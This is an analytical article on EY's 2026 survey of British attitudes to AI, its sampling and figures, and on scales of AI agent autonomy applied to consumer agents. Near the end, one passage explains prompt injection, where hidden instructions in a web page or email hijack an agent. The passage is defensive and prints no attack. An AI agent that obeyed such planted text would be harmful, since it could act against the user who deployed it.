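# EY's 2026 survey of Britons on AI: 74% use it, 14% are comfortable with full autonomy

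## The survey and what EY reported about the UK

On 5 May 2026 the accounting and consulting firm EY reported that 74% of the people it surveyed in the United Kingdom had used artificial intelligence (AI) in the past six months, and that 14% would be comfortable relying on fully autonomous, agent-led systems. Both figures come from the EY AI Sentiment Study, a yearly international survey of how adults use and feel about AI, which some EY documents call an Index, a Survey or a Report. EY's short press release on the British results, *UK embraces AI at scale, with trust and governance rising* (2026), focuses on the gap between the two figures.

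Assistive AI gives information or recommendations while a person decides and acts, as when a chatbot suggests hotels and the traveller books one. Autonomous AI acts for a person without that person approving the action first. An AI agent, or "agentic" system, pursues a goal through several steps, using tools such as a browser or a payment account.

Most of the UK uses EY listed are everyday ones. Some 35% of respondents had used AI to get customer support, 31% to find the best driving or travel route, and 26% to help identify possible medical symptoms. More broadly, half had consciously used AI as part of a health or wellness experience, and 35% had used it in financial activities. These percentages can't be added together, because one person can appear in several of them. EY surveyed 1,013 people in the UK, so the 74% who use AI are about 750 people, and the 14% who are comfortable with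 full autonomy are about 140.

The UK release also includes figures on trust in companies and governments, fear of hacking, the benefits people want from AI, and training. Matthew Ringelheim, who leads EY's AI work in the UK and Ireland, concluded that trust "is not keeping pace with technological capability". He urged organisations to respond with strong data foundations, clear accountability and visible human oversight.

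EY's UK release omits the question wording and the interview dates. Two longer reports on the same survey contain much of the missing detail. EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) is the global report. EY's *From adoption to autonomy* (2026) covers Australia and New Zealand, and its appendix lists the number of respondents in every market, including Britain.

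### EY and its commercial interest

EY, short for Ernst & Young, is a network of legally separate firms that work under one name. It is the third-largest accounting firm in the world, according to *EY Global Revenue Grows to $57 Billion in FY 2026* (Bramwell, 2026), and has 415,000 staff, according to Diario Financiero's *EY desafía a Deloitte en outsourcing mientras acelera el crecimiento*. Its largest business is assurance, which mostly means auditing company accounts. Assurance brought in $18.9 billion of EY's $57 billion revenue in the year to June 2026, and consulting brought in $17.4 billion, according to *EY revenue hits USD $57 billion as AI demand surges* (Bacudo, 2026). The rest came from tax work and advice on strategy and deals.

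AI is a growing part of what EY sells. Its sales of AI services rose 49% in the same year, the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in *EY* (2026), and EY and Microsoft announced a joint $1 billion investment to speed up businesses' adoption of AI. Diario Financiero reported that EY credited the growth of its consulting arm to helping clients put AI into practice.

The firm also earns money from worries about AI adoption. On 7 April 2026, four weeks before the UK release, EY (2026) announced AI assurance services covering diagnostics, governance, risk management and controls. In the same announcement, it introduced AI agents into the software that 130,000 EY staff use on 160,000 audit engagements, so EY both uses agentic AI heavily and sells advice about it.

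Ringelheim's advice matches some of the services EY sells. A company that follows it and wants to demonstrate accountability and oversight will need someone to design the controls and someone to check them, and EY offers both. The headline figures also suit EY's business, since the 74% who use AI suggest a large market, and the fact that only 14% are comfortable with full autonomy suggests a problem that clients might pay to solve.

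None of this is evidence that EY miscounted, and its percentages deserve as much credit as those of any similar survey. A commercial sponsor has more room to influence the questions, the headline figures and the recommendations. EY's emphasis varied between documents. When EY (2026) announced the survey's global results in March, it led with the claim that autonomous AI was "no longer theoretical", because 16% of respondents across all markets had already used it. In May, its British headline figure was the small share of people who would be comfortable with autonomous AI. EY's recommendations warrant the same caution as any supplier's advice.

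### How EY ran the survey

The study began in October 2024 with a 15-minute online questionnaire for 1,016 Australians. EY extended it to 15 countries a few months later. The 2026 edition is the second international wave and covers 23 markets. EY ran it in-house through EY Studio+ and names no outside polling company in its description of the method.

Respondents answered online in December 2025 and January 2026. EY labels the results "March 2026" in the charts of its Australia and New Zealand report, which is when it published the wave. The question about use covers the previous six months, so the 74% describes behaviour between roughly June 2025 and January 2026. The answers were already at least three months old when the UK release appeared.

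EY used a quota sample, with targets for age (18 and over), gender and location taken from each market's census. If the census showed that women made up 51% of a country's adults, for example, researchers would reserve 510 of 1,000 places for women, divide the places by age and region the same way, and invite people until every group was full. EY's British sample had 515 women and 498 men. It included 122 members of Gen Z, 294 millennials, 263 members of Generation X, 299 baby boomers and 35 members of the older Silent Generation.

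EY set quotas for age, gender and location, so its British sample should resemble the adult population quite closely in those respects. Open web polls tend to attract some groups more than others. Quotas cap the number of respondents from each group, so EY's British figures cannot come mainly from young men in London.

The quotas do much less to make the sample representative in other respects. A 60-year-old who agrees to fill in a web questionnaire about AI may be keener on technology than one who ignores the invitation, yet the first represents both in the sample. The sample can also differ from the population in traits that EY did not control, such as income and education. Nearly six in ten of the British respondents had a degree. People without internet access could not take part. EY says its results for markets such as India and Brazil represent only people who are online, and the same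 caution applies, less strongly, to Britain. People who are never online are unlikely to have knowingly used a chatbot, so leaving them out probably raises the 74% figure a little.

EY calls its method "random stratified sampling" with quotas. In a textbook stratified sample, researchers divide the population into groups and then draw names at random from a complete list of each group, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. EY's methodology notes contain no description of such a list and no response rate. This limits what a margin of error can tell a reader. For a purely random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is

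1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 1,013 respondents, the margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points for the 74% figure and about 2.1 points for the 14% figure. These margins cover only random sampling error, so the true uncertainty is larger by an unknown amount. Either figure could plausibly be off by several points, but not by enough to close the 60-point gap between them. Results for a single British age group are much less precise. For the 122 Gen Z respondents, the margin is up to nine points.

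EY also weighted the results so that each market counts equally in the global averages, a rule it sums up as "one market, one voice". Sweden's 500 respondents count as much as the 1,505 in the United States, and Britain counts as much as India. The weighting does not affect the British percentages, but it means that EY's global averages describe the average market rather than the average person.

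### Fifteen countries or twenty-three?

The UK release describes a smaller survey than EY's other documents on the 2026 study do. In the release, EY wrote that it had surveyed 15,000 people from 15 countries, including 1,000 consumers in the UK. The global report and the March announcement both put the total at 18,152 people in 23 markets, and the sample sizes that EY lists by market in the Australia and New Zealand report add up to the same number. EY's *Nearly half of global consumers now use AI to guide savings* (2026), published eleven days before the UK release, also refers to more than 18,000 people in 23 countries.

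The smaller numbers come from the 2025 wave. EY's *How a license to lead can transform human potential* (2025) reports that the company surveyed 15,060 people in 15 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. The British press release for that wave, *UK's AI adoption surges in daily life, but lags behind* (2025), has almost the same sentence about 15,000 people from 15 countries. Someone at EY most likely reused the old text without updating it.

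The UK release repeats the old sentence, but its results don't come from the old data. Between EY's 2025 figures and the new release, British AI use rose from 70% to 74%, and the share using AI to find routes rose from 20% to 31%. The new figures also match the 23-market wave described in the Australia and New Zealand report. Of the 1,013 British respondents in that wave, 497 (49%) had deliberately used AI for health and 351 (35%) for financial services, and the UK release gives these shares as "half" and 35%. Both documents put overall British use at 74%.

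| | UK release, May 2026 | 2025 wave | 2026 wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 15,000 | 15,060 | 18,152 |
| Countries or markets | 15 | 15 | 23 |
| UK respondents who had used AI | 74% | 70% | 74% |

The sentence cannot refer to part of the 2026 survey either. All 15 original countries took part again, but some of their sample sizes changed, and the samples now total 14,095 people.

So the British percentages are still correct, and they come from the 23-market wave. The slip matters more for comparisons between Britain and the rest of the world over time, because EY's global average for 2026 includes eight markets that were absent in 2025: Denmark, Finland, Hong Kong, Ireland, Italy, Mexico, Norway and Singapore. Part of any change in that average may reflect their addition.

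### How the press carried the story

Trade and business outlets quickly picked up the release and kept close to its wording. CFOtech UK's *UK consumers use AI widely but trust lags, EY finds* (2026) appeared the next day and repeated as fact that the survey covered 15,000 people in 15 countries. City AM's *Britain is using AI, but wants a human boss*, ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK*, and TechRadar's *'Trust is not keeping pace with technological capability'* left out the sample size. All three quoted Ringelheim but no survey specialist.

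Some news reports slightly changed EY's wording. EY had reported how many people would be "comfortable relying on" fully autonomous systems. TechRadar kept that phrase in the body of its article, but its summary said that only 14% "would trust" autonomous agents. Trust is a willingness to depend on something that could let one down, and a person can have it without feeling comfortable, or feel comfortable without it. ITPro presented a figure about training in AI generally as one about training in the workplace. City AM's headline used the phrase "human boss", which suggests a finding about who should be in charge at work, although EY had presented the 14% as a result about consumers.

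## What counts as having used AI

The 74% are the British respondents who told EY they had "used or interacted with any type of AI" in the past six months. Someone who asked a shop's chatbot about a late parcel once in that time counts the same as someone who works with ChatGPT all day.

EY names seven types of AI and describes each in a few words:

- conversational AI, which chats with the user
- generative AI, which creates content
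- computer vision, which can interpret images or faces
- predictive AI, which makes predictions
- physical AI, which sits inside devices
- avatars, meaning characters that AI generates
- agentic AI, which acts on the user's behalf

Some products fit several of these descriptions, such as ChatGPT, which both chats and creates content. EY's Australia and New Zealand report gives the share of people who had used each type of AI, but it doesn't cover Britain. In Australia, 77% had used some type of AI, but only 50% reported using conversational AI and 44% generative AI. So more than a third of the Australians EY counted as users did not report using conversational AI. In New Zealand, 80% had used some type and 56% reported conversational AI. If British users resemble Australians and New Zealanders, only about half of British adults would have reported chatting with an AI.

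### Contact and choice

People can come into contact with AI without knowing it, or knowingly but without having chosen it, as when a company replaces its phone line with a chatbot. Four everyday cases show how EY's measure treats these differences.

A map app that forecasts traffic and picks a road fits the description of predictive AI, and EY included route-finding in its list of activities. But the survey counts a driver who follows the app every morning only if they think of it as AI. Reported use of AI for routes rose from 20% in EY's *UK's AI adoption surges in daily life* (2025) to 31% a year later. This was probably because people had started to think of software they already used as AI, or because the apps had added features with an AI label, since it is unlikely that one Briton in nine took up route planners during 2025.

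Using a shop's chatbot may not count as using AI. Some chatbots run on a language model, while others follow a fixed script in which the customer picks from a menu and gets a stored reply. EY's item on customer support gives "chatbots on websites" as its example and doesn't distinguish between the two kinds. Some of the 35% of British respondents who reported using AI customer support may therefore have used only scripted chatbots.

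A bank may also use AI to check each card payment for fraud. The customer sees nothing unless the bank blocks a payment, and most people would say the bank used AI and the customer did not. But EY's phrase "interacted with" could cover the customer, and the survey's list of financial activities includes protecting personal information or data. A customer who assumes banks use AI for this might report it, while another with the same account at the same bank might not.

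A person searching for a website may see a summary written by generative AI above the results. Reading it is an interaction in EY's sense, although the person never asked for it. Whether they report it depends on whether they noticed the AI label and still remember it when they answer the survey.

King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* describes a June 2026 poll of 2,055 UK adults. In it, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to, and 42% deliberately limited how much AI they used. Some of the 74% in EY's survey who use AI are probably also trying to limit their use.

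EY's 74% is best read as the share of people who could recall at least one contact with something they recognised as AI. It excludes people whose only contact was a fraud check they didn't notice, but includes those who noticed an AI search summary they hadn't requested.

EY also asked about deliberate use of AI in six areas of life, and all six figures are lower than 74%. Of the 1,013 British respondents, 59% had deliberately used AI as consumers or shoppers, 55% for technology and entertainment, 51% for energy and mobility (which includes route-finding), 49% for health, 39% for government services and 35% for financial services.

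According to the notes on EY's charts, the percentages for single activities cover only people who had consciously used AI in that area of life. But in Australia the seven financial activities add up to just 71%. Everyone who had used AI for financial reasons should have picked at least one of them, so the total should be at least 100%, unless many chose an option that EY left off the chart. The figures make more sense as shares of all respondents, which is how EY's *UK embraces AI at scale* (2026) presents the British ones.

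### What other British surveys found

Several organisations asked Britons about AI at around the same time, and most of them got a lower figure than EY.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) first showed people a broad definition of AI that covered Alexa and Siri, online recommendations, face recognition for unlocking a phone, and self-driving vehicles, as well as chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) ran a much larger survey and calculated a figure for generative AI alone. DSIT also has an older tracker of public attitudes, but the results in its *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) date from a year before EY's fieldwork.

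Ofcom, the communications regulator, asked about AI in its yearly survey of media habits and reported the results in *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026). The research company Verian polled people in December 2025, within EY's fieldwork period, and published its findings in *Despite widespread concerns, nearly seven in ten Britons use AI* (2026). The polling firm YouGov also asked about AI that month, and its most recent figure, from October 2026, appears in *Britons are concerned about AI*.

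| Survey | What people reported | Period | Fieldwork and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY | Using or interacting with any type of AI | 6 months | Dec 2025 to Jan 2026; 1,013 UK adults aged 18+; online quota sample | 74% |
| ONS | Knowingly using AI, broadly defined | 12 months | June 2026; 3,510 adults aged 16+ in Great Britain; random sample | About 67% (33% had not) |
| DSIT | Using generative AI | 3 months | Nov 2025 to Mar 2026; 30,698 UK adults aged 16+; random addresses, web or paper | 59% |
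| Verian | Using AI tools such as ChatGPT for at least one purpose | Current use | 12 to 15 Dec 2025; 1,427 adults aged 18+ in Great Britain; random-sample panel, online | 69% |
| Ofcom | Using AI tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini | Current use | Sept to Nov 2025; 7,533 UK adults aged 16+; online panels and face-to-face interviews | 54% |
| YouGov | Using AI "frequently" or "never" | Current use | Dec 2025; UK adults | 34% frequently, 37% never |
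| YouGov | Using AI every week | Weekly | Oct 2026; Britons | About half |

Different definitions explain a good part of the spread. DSIT's 59% excludes anyone whose only AI was a voice assistant such as Alexa or a robot such as a vacuum cleaner. In the past three months, 54% of adults had used an AI-powered digital assistant, almost as many as had used AI that writes text (56%). Including the people DSIT left out would raise its figure above 59%, and EY's measure counts them along with other kinds of users. EY also asked about the past six months, while DSIT asked about three, so people had more time to come into contact with AI at least once.

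The ONS result is harder to reconcile with EY's. ONS used a definition about as broad as EY's and a period twice as long, and it interviewed people five or six months later, when AI had spread further. These differences should have pushed its figure above 74%, but it was about 67%. ONS asked whether people had knowingly used AI, which could have lowered its figure a little, but probably not by seven points, because EY's respondents could also report only the contact they knew about. The gap is also too large to be due to chance alone. The most likely explanation is that EY's online sample contained a higher share of AI users than the population does.

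Such a difference would arise most easily among older people. ONS found that 66% of those aged 70 and over had not knowingly used AI in the past year, against 18% of those aged 30 to 49. DSIT found that 78% of people aged 75 to 84, and 46% of those aged 85 and over, had used the internet in the past three months. EY's older respondents were all online and willing to answer a web questionnaire.

Surveys that use random sampling can still produce different results. Verian put use of chatbots and similar tools at 69% and Ofcom at 54%, although both named much the same products. Verian polled people only online, over less than four days. Ofcom interviewed some people face to face and did most of its fieldwork earlier. DSIT posted paper questionnaires to some households, particularly in deprived areas and where it expected every resident to be 65 or over, so it reached people whom an online poll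 misses. But only about one in five of the adults it approached took part.

Small choices in counting also change the result. The data tables in Verian's *Polling Methodological Note* (2026) suggest that its 69% figure includes 20 people who preferred not to say whether they used AI tools. The figure is 68% without them. A separate question in the same poll about how often people used AI tools gives 66%.

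### How often people use AI

EY's release described AI as part of everyday life for many people. Its headline measure can't establish that, because it counts someone who used AI once in six months the same as someone who used it every day. Other surveys measured how often people used AI.

DSIT found that 75% of people who used generative AI did so at least once a week, and 35% at least daily. Since 59% of adults used it at all, about 44% of adults were weekly users and 21% were daily users. Verian separately found similar shares, with 43% using AI tools at least a few times a week and 21% at least once a day. YouGov's figure of about half for October 2026 is a little higher, as one would expect ten months later.

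Daily use looks even rarer under a stricter definition. According to Deloitte's *Digital Consumer Trends*, 63% of UK adults have used a generative AI application at some point, but only 10% use a standalone one every day. "Standalone" excludes AI features inside other products, such as search engines or word processors. Trying AI is also more common than using it regularly abroad. In Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 61% of people across several countries had ever used an AI system, and 34% had done so in the past week.

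About three in four British adults who answer online surveys can recall some contact with AI. Fewer than half used a chatbot or similar tool weekly when EY did its fieldwork, and about one in five used one daily. A company planning a service for habitual AI users should start from the weekly and daily figures.

### From 70% to 74%

Sampling error alone could nearly account for the rise in British use between EY's two waves. The margin for the difference between two years is larger than the margin for either year by itself, because chance affects both figures:

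1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/1,000 + 0.74 × 0.26/1,013) ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 points.

The 3.9-point margin of error assumes about 1,000 British respondents in 2025, the average for each country in that wave. The 4.0-point rise is only just statistically significant, and rounding could affect whether it is. If the exact figures were 70.4% and 73.6%, the rise would be 3.2 points and would not be significant. EY used a quota sample, so the real margin is probably wider, and if it were a tenth wider, even a 4.0-point rise would not be significant.

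The question may have changed too. In 2025, EY reported that 70% had "consciously used AI in their daily lives". The 2026 measure, "used or interacted with any type of AI", sounds broader, since the use doesn't have to be conscious or part of daily life. If EY asked respondents the question in these different words, the change in wording could explain part of the rise to 74%.

British use has probably grown, though. Ofcom's *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025* (2025) found that 31% of adults had used AI tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and a year later the figure was 54%. Ofcom warns that changes in its method make this year's trends only indicative, but those changes are unlikely to explain the whole 23-point rise. EY's broad measure was already at 70% before much of that growth. A person who had used Alexa in 2024 and took up ChatGPT in 2025 could count as an AI user in both waves,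 so EY's figure would not show the change.

EY's 2025 release also put use at work at 44% in the UK, compared with 67% globally. EY described this as the share of respondents who used AI in their professional roles, which could mean a share of everyone surveyed or only of those with jobs. The second reading fits other surveys better. About 69% of EY's 2026 British sample were in work, and 44% of a group that size is 30% of all adults. Verian found in December 2025 that 30% of adults used AI tools for work, and DSIT's results imply about 32%. But those surveys took place a year later, and use at work has probably grown. EY's 2026 UK release gives no new figure for use at work.

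Use may also have changed since EY's fieldwork ended. In September 2026, LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reported an Opinium poll in which almost one in four Britons had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could one day threaten humanity. Most had cut down rather than stopped. A measure that requires only one contact with AI in six months would still count nearly all of them as users.

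### The graduates in the sample

EY lists 594 British respondents with a degree, 386 who had finished high school or the equivalent and 23 who had not. The breakdown omits the other ten. Graduates made up 59% of the sample, and EY set no quota for education.

Graduates make up a much smaller share of the population. Verian weighted its poll to match the ONS's Annual Population Survey, in which graduates under 70 are 32% of adults in Great Britain. Adding older graduates might bring the total to around 35%. Verian's sample had too many graduates too. Before weighting, 39% of its respondents were graduates under 70, even though they came from a random-sample panel. Weighting corrected this, but EY does not mention making a similar correction.

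EY's respondents were more highly educated than DSIT's, and graduates use AI more. DSIT found that 75% of people with a degree-level qualification had used generative AI in the past three months, compared with 48% of those with other qualifications and 19% of those with none. At these rates, if DSIT's respondents had been as highly educated as EY's, about 63% of them would have used it, instead of 59%.

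The same reasoning can be applied to the 74%, with some assumptions, because EY has not published British use by education. Suppose that 86% of the graduates in its sample had used AI and 56% of the others. Together these rates produce the reported result:

0.59 × 86% + 0.41 × 56% ≈ 74%.

Now keep the rates and change the mix to 35% graduates and 65% others:

0.35 × 86% + 0.65 × 56% ≈ 67%.

The size of the correction depends on how far apart the two groups are and on the share of adults who are graduates, which is uncertain. DSIT's rates add up to its overall figure only if at least roughly two in five adults have a "degree-level" qualification, so DSIT seems to count more people as graduates than Verian's benchmark does. EY offered no obvious category for people with qualifications such as a higher vocational diploma, and some of them may have chosen "degree". The table below therefore uses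 two graduate shares, and each cell shows what the 74% would become.

| Assumed gap in AI use between graduates and others | If 35% of adults are graduates | If 45% of adults are graduates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 72% | 73% |
| 20 points | 69% | 71% |
| 30 points | 67% | 70% |

DSIT's 27-point gap between people with degrees and people with other qualifications would put the answer near the bottom row, which probably overstates the correction. Older people are less likely to have degrees and less likely to use AI, so part of DSIT's gap is a difference between age groups, and EY had already set quotas for age. A gap of 10 to 20 points within each age group seems more reasonable, though EY has published no British figure that can confirm it.

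Including people who are offline lowers the figure further. About 5% of adults had not used the internet in the past three months, according to DSIT. If none of them had used AI, 74% of online adults would be about 70% of all adults. People who are offline are also less likely to have degrees, so this correction overlaps with the one for education, and the two should not simply be added.

The evidence suggests that a fairer estimate of the percentage of British adults who knowingly had some contact with AI in those six months is in the high 60s to low 70s, close to the ONS figure of 67%. That is still a large majority, and "nearly three-quarters" exaggerates it only modestly.

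### Britain's place among the 23 markets

Britain, at 74%, ranks 21st of the 23 markets for AI use. Only France, at 73%, and Japan, at 69%, are lower. Australia is just above Britain at 77%, followed by the United States at 78% and Sweden at 79%. China and India are highest, at 98% each. EY's *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026) puts the average across all markets at 84%, ten points above Britain. In 2025 the gap was 12 points, but that average covered fewer countries.

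Britain's exact position means little because Britain, France and Australia each had about 1,000 respondents, too few to separate Britain reliably from France, one point below, or Australia, three points above. Britain's differences from the United States, Sweden and Japan are just large enough to stand out from sampling error. Britain could therefore be anywhere from 20th to 22nd, near the bottom in any case.

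Comparisons with the countries at the top of the table are weaker. In India, 909 of EY's 1,003 respondents had a degree, so the 98% usage figure describes highly educated people who are online. The British sample also had many graduates, but that should have raised Britain's figure, so it doesn't explain the country's low rank. Far smaller shares of the German and Italian respondents were graduates, about 40% in each country, yet more of them reported using AI than in Britain, at 80% and 81%.

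## What makes an AI system fully autonomous

In most of the everyday AI use that EY counted, AI assists and a person still decides. The 14% figure is about "fully autonomous, agent-led systems", a phrase that could cover anything from a shopping app to a driverless car. EY's global report comes closest to a definition, describing autonomous systems as acting on people's behalf "without human intervention". That could mean either that people don't intervene or that they are unable to.

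A system's autonomy depends on who decides what to do, who does it, and who can stop or change it. Someone who looks up a train, picks it and pays for it has all three roles. If an app picks the train and the traveller pays, the app has taken over part of the decision. If the app also pays, the traveller's control depends on whether they hear about the purchase in time and can stop it.

### Capability, automation and agency

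Autonomy is different from capability, which is what a system is able to do, though people often confuse the two. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, which makes it a choice separate from capability. An agent that could book any train in Europe but must check every step with the traveller is less autonomous than a much weaker program that does one simple job unattended.

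In everyday speech, automation usually means a machine carrying out a fixed rule, such as adding £20 to a travel card whenever the balance falls below £5. Engineers use the word more broadly. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US aviation regulator, defines it as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. That definition also covers AI agents, so older scales of "automation" cover much the same thing as newer scales of "autonomy".

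Agency, the pursuit of a goal through several steps, grows with the tools a system has. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent with low agency and high autonomy, which can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background unsupervised. Another agent might have dozens of tools and still ask its user for feedback before using them.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorised it. A non-refundable ticket is equally hard to return whether the traveller approved the purchase or an agent made it unprompted.

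### A ten-level scale

Engineers have ranked these arrangements since the 1970s. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). The table applies their ten levels to a traveller in Leeds who needs to be in London by noon on Friday.

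| Level | What the computer does | The train ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The traveller finds a train, chooses it and pays |
| 2 | Lists all the options | An app shows every train and fare |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It shows the three best |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends the 9:15 |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It buys a ticket for the 9:15 once the traveller taps "approve" |
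| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It will buy the ticket in ten minutes unless the traveller cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It buys the ticket and sends a receipt |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It buys the ticket, and the traveller finds out by checking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It buys the ticket and sends a message only if its software rates the purchase as unusual |
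| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It buys the ticket without notice, and the traveller can't stop it |

Up to level 4 the traveller makes the purchase, so a bad suggestion costs them money only if they follow it. The app still has some influence, because at levels 3 and 4 it may not show them a slower train at half the price.

Level 5 is neither clearly assistive nor clearly autonomous. The software makes the purchase rather than just advising on it, but only after the traveller agrees.

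At level 6, by contrast, a traveller who does nothing, perhaps because they are asleep or their phone has run out of battery, gets a ticket. This is the first level at which a purchase can go through without anyone's approval, so autonomous AI in the usual sense starts here, well before the top of the scale.

From level 7 up, the traveller can only try to undo the purchase. At levels 8 and 9 they may learn about a mistake too late to return even a refundable ticket, and at level 10 they have no say.

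Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A travel app might search every timetable and rank the fares by itself, then leave the choice and the payment to the traveller. A single automation level for the whole app would not show which stages are automated.

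### A scale based on the user's role

The ten levels work best for a single decision. An agent makes many decisions in one job, such as which websites to search and whether a train seat without a table will do. Feng and colleagues therefore ranked agents by the role that remains for the user. They described how an imagined agent would handle the same research request at five levels, L1 to L5, with its AI model, tools and computer unchanged. Their method also works for buying a train ticket.

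At L1 the user is an *operator*. The traveller plans and books the trip, and the agent helps on request, perhaps by comparing two fares. It may suggest things, but it doesn't act on its suggestions until the traveller agrees. At L2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the traveller edits it, and they divide the work, so the agent might look for trains while the traveller finds a hotel. The traveller can take over the agent's share at any time. Feng and colleagues put Operator, an early web-browsing agent from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, at L2, even though it shares its name with the user's role at L1.

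At L3 the agent takes the lead and the user is a *consultant*. The agent plans the booking and asks about preferences, such as whether a low price matters more than an early arrival. The traveller can pause it and request changes, but may no longer be able to take over the booking. At L4 the user is an *approver*. The agent chooses the 9:15 by itself and contacts the traveller only if it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a step that requires approval, such as payment. The traveller can specify those steps beforehand.

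At L5 the user is an *observer*. The agent searches, chooses and pays. The traveller can read a log of its activity and shut it down with an emergency switch, but can't otherwise direct it. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions, such as a closed test environment or a task so complex that a person's input would make the result worse.

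On the older scale, the big change for the traveller is losing the right to approve the purchase, after level 5. On the newer one, the traveller can still approve the payment at L4 but has already lost the ability to take over and most of their influence on the plan. The top levels also differ. An L5 agent that logs the purchase is closest to level 8 on the older scale, because the traveller can find out about the purchase by checking the log.

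The names of the levels can also mislead, because different scales use the same name differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is the "consultant" and helps only when a person asks. On Feng and colleagues' scale, however, the consultant is the user, and the agent runs the job.

Feng and colleagues also proposed a way to measure an agent's level. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. Otherwise the tester gradually adds human involvement, starting with simple approvals, until the agent reaches that rate. This partly undoes their separation of autonomy from capability. An agent that bought the wrong ticket would fail the first round and get a lower autonomy rating, even though it had acted without consulting anyone.

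### Hard cases for the word "fully"

Both scales focus on what a person does while the system is working and give little weight to what that person settled beforehand. A standing order that pays the rent every month would be at level 7 or 8, as high as an agent that buys train tickets unprompted, because nobody approves the individual payments. But the account holder has already chosen the amount, the payee and the date, which leaves the bank's computer no decisions to make.

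A thermostat has slightly more to decide, since it measures the room's temperature and turns the boiler on or off. It even fits the textbook definition that Feng and colleagues take from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. It can run for years without attention, but anyone in the room can turn the dial, so it isn't fully autonomous in the L5 sense, which rules out user input.

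A bank's fraud system can block a card payment within seconds, against the cardholder's wishes. It is hard to say whose control should count in judging how autonomous the system is. The cardholder can often get the block lifted by confirming the payment or ringing the bank, but had no say in the original decision. The bank set up the system and can change it. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request for the agent's services, which here is arguably the bank. If so, their scale leaves out the cardholder, who is most affected by the decision.

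Suppose a shopping agent can spend up to £50 without asking and needs approval for anything above that. It would buy a £30 train ticket at level 7 and a £120 ticket at level 5. The agent would be L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the user still approves larger purchases. If the user raised the limit to £5,000, the agent would stay at L4 but rarely ask for approval.

The passenger in a driverless taxi chooses the destination and may be able to make the car pull over, but can't steer. If roadworks close the street, a worker in a remote support centre may tell the car how to get round them. The taxi looks fully autonomous to the passenger, but the company that runs it has to keep people on duty. A car's level on the standard scale for driving automation, SAE J3016, also depends on where and when it can drive itself. A level 4 car drives itself only in certain places or conditions, such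 as within one city, and only level 5 covers everywhere a human could drive.

*Defining AI Agents* reports that no fully autonomous AI agents are in operation yet. Under a strict definition, this is roughly right for consumer products, which normally let the user intervene. It is less convincing for research, where testers routinely leave agents to complete whole tasks in closed environments. An agent may also fall short of full autonomy only because its maker added an approval step, so a low level of autonomy is not evidence of low ability.

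### What consumer agents in Britain could do in late 2026

On 2 December 2026, OpenAI launched Dots in the UK for ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers. A dot is an AI agent with its own computer and browser in the cloud. When OpenAI announced the product, Shivam (2026) reported in *OpenAI DevDay 2026* that a dot keeps working after the conversation ends and can follow up on tasks without a new instruction.

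The reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* connected a dot to his email. Without a specific request, it found that a German website was taking preorders for his forthcoming book with an old description that he and his publisher had discussed changing. When he asked it to book a birthday meal, it found a table but did not reserve it without his authorisation. The same agent gathered information unprompted but stopped at level 5 for the booking.

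TechRadar reports that users of Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, can choose which actions a dot must ask about, which are approved in advance and which it can take independently. Users can also see what a dot is working on and stop its tasks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. These controls keep a dot below L5, even when it does a particular job without approval.

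OpenAI's help pages describe similar controls across ChatGPT. For connected apps such as email, the "Always ask" setting requires approval even for reading information, while "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read without asking. For ChatGPT agent, a feature that performs tasks on websites and in apps, OpenAI requires the user to confirm high-impact actions and, on certain sites, to supervise the agent as it works. The company warns that some risks remain despite these measures, including prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack the agent.

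OpenAI is stricter about payments. On 13 November 2026 it introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot pay with the user's card, but only for some subscribers in the United States. The user sees the seller, the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. Users of the first version must approve each purchase individually, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026). This limits the agent to level 5 for these purchases, even if the user wants level 7.

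OpenAI plans to relax this rule by letting users set a spending limit, choose types of product and decide how long the permission lasts, according to NDTV's *ChatGPT Can Now Shop And Pay For You* (2026). OpenAI says it needs more safeguards before it can offer this widely. The card network Visa also expects agents to ask consumers to approve most purchases at first, Fortune (2026) reported.

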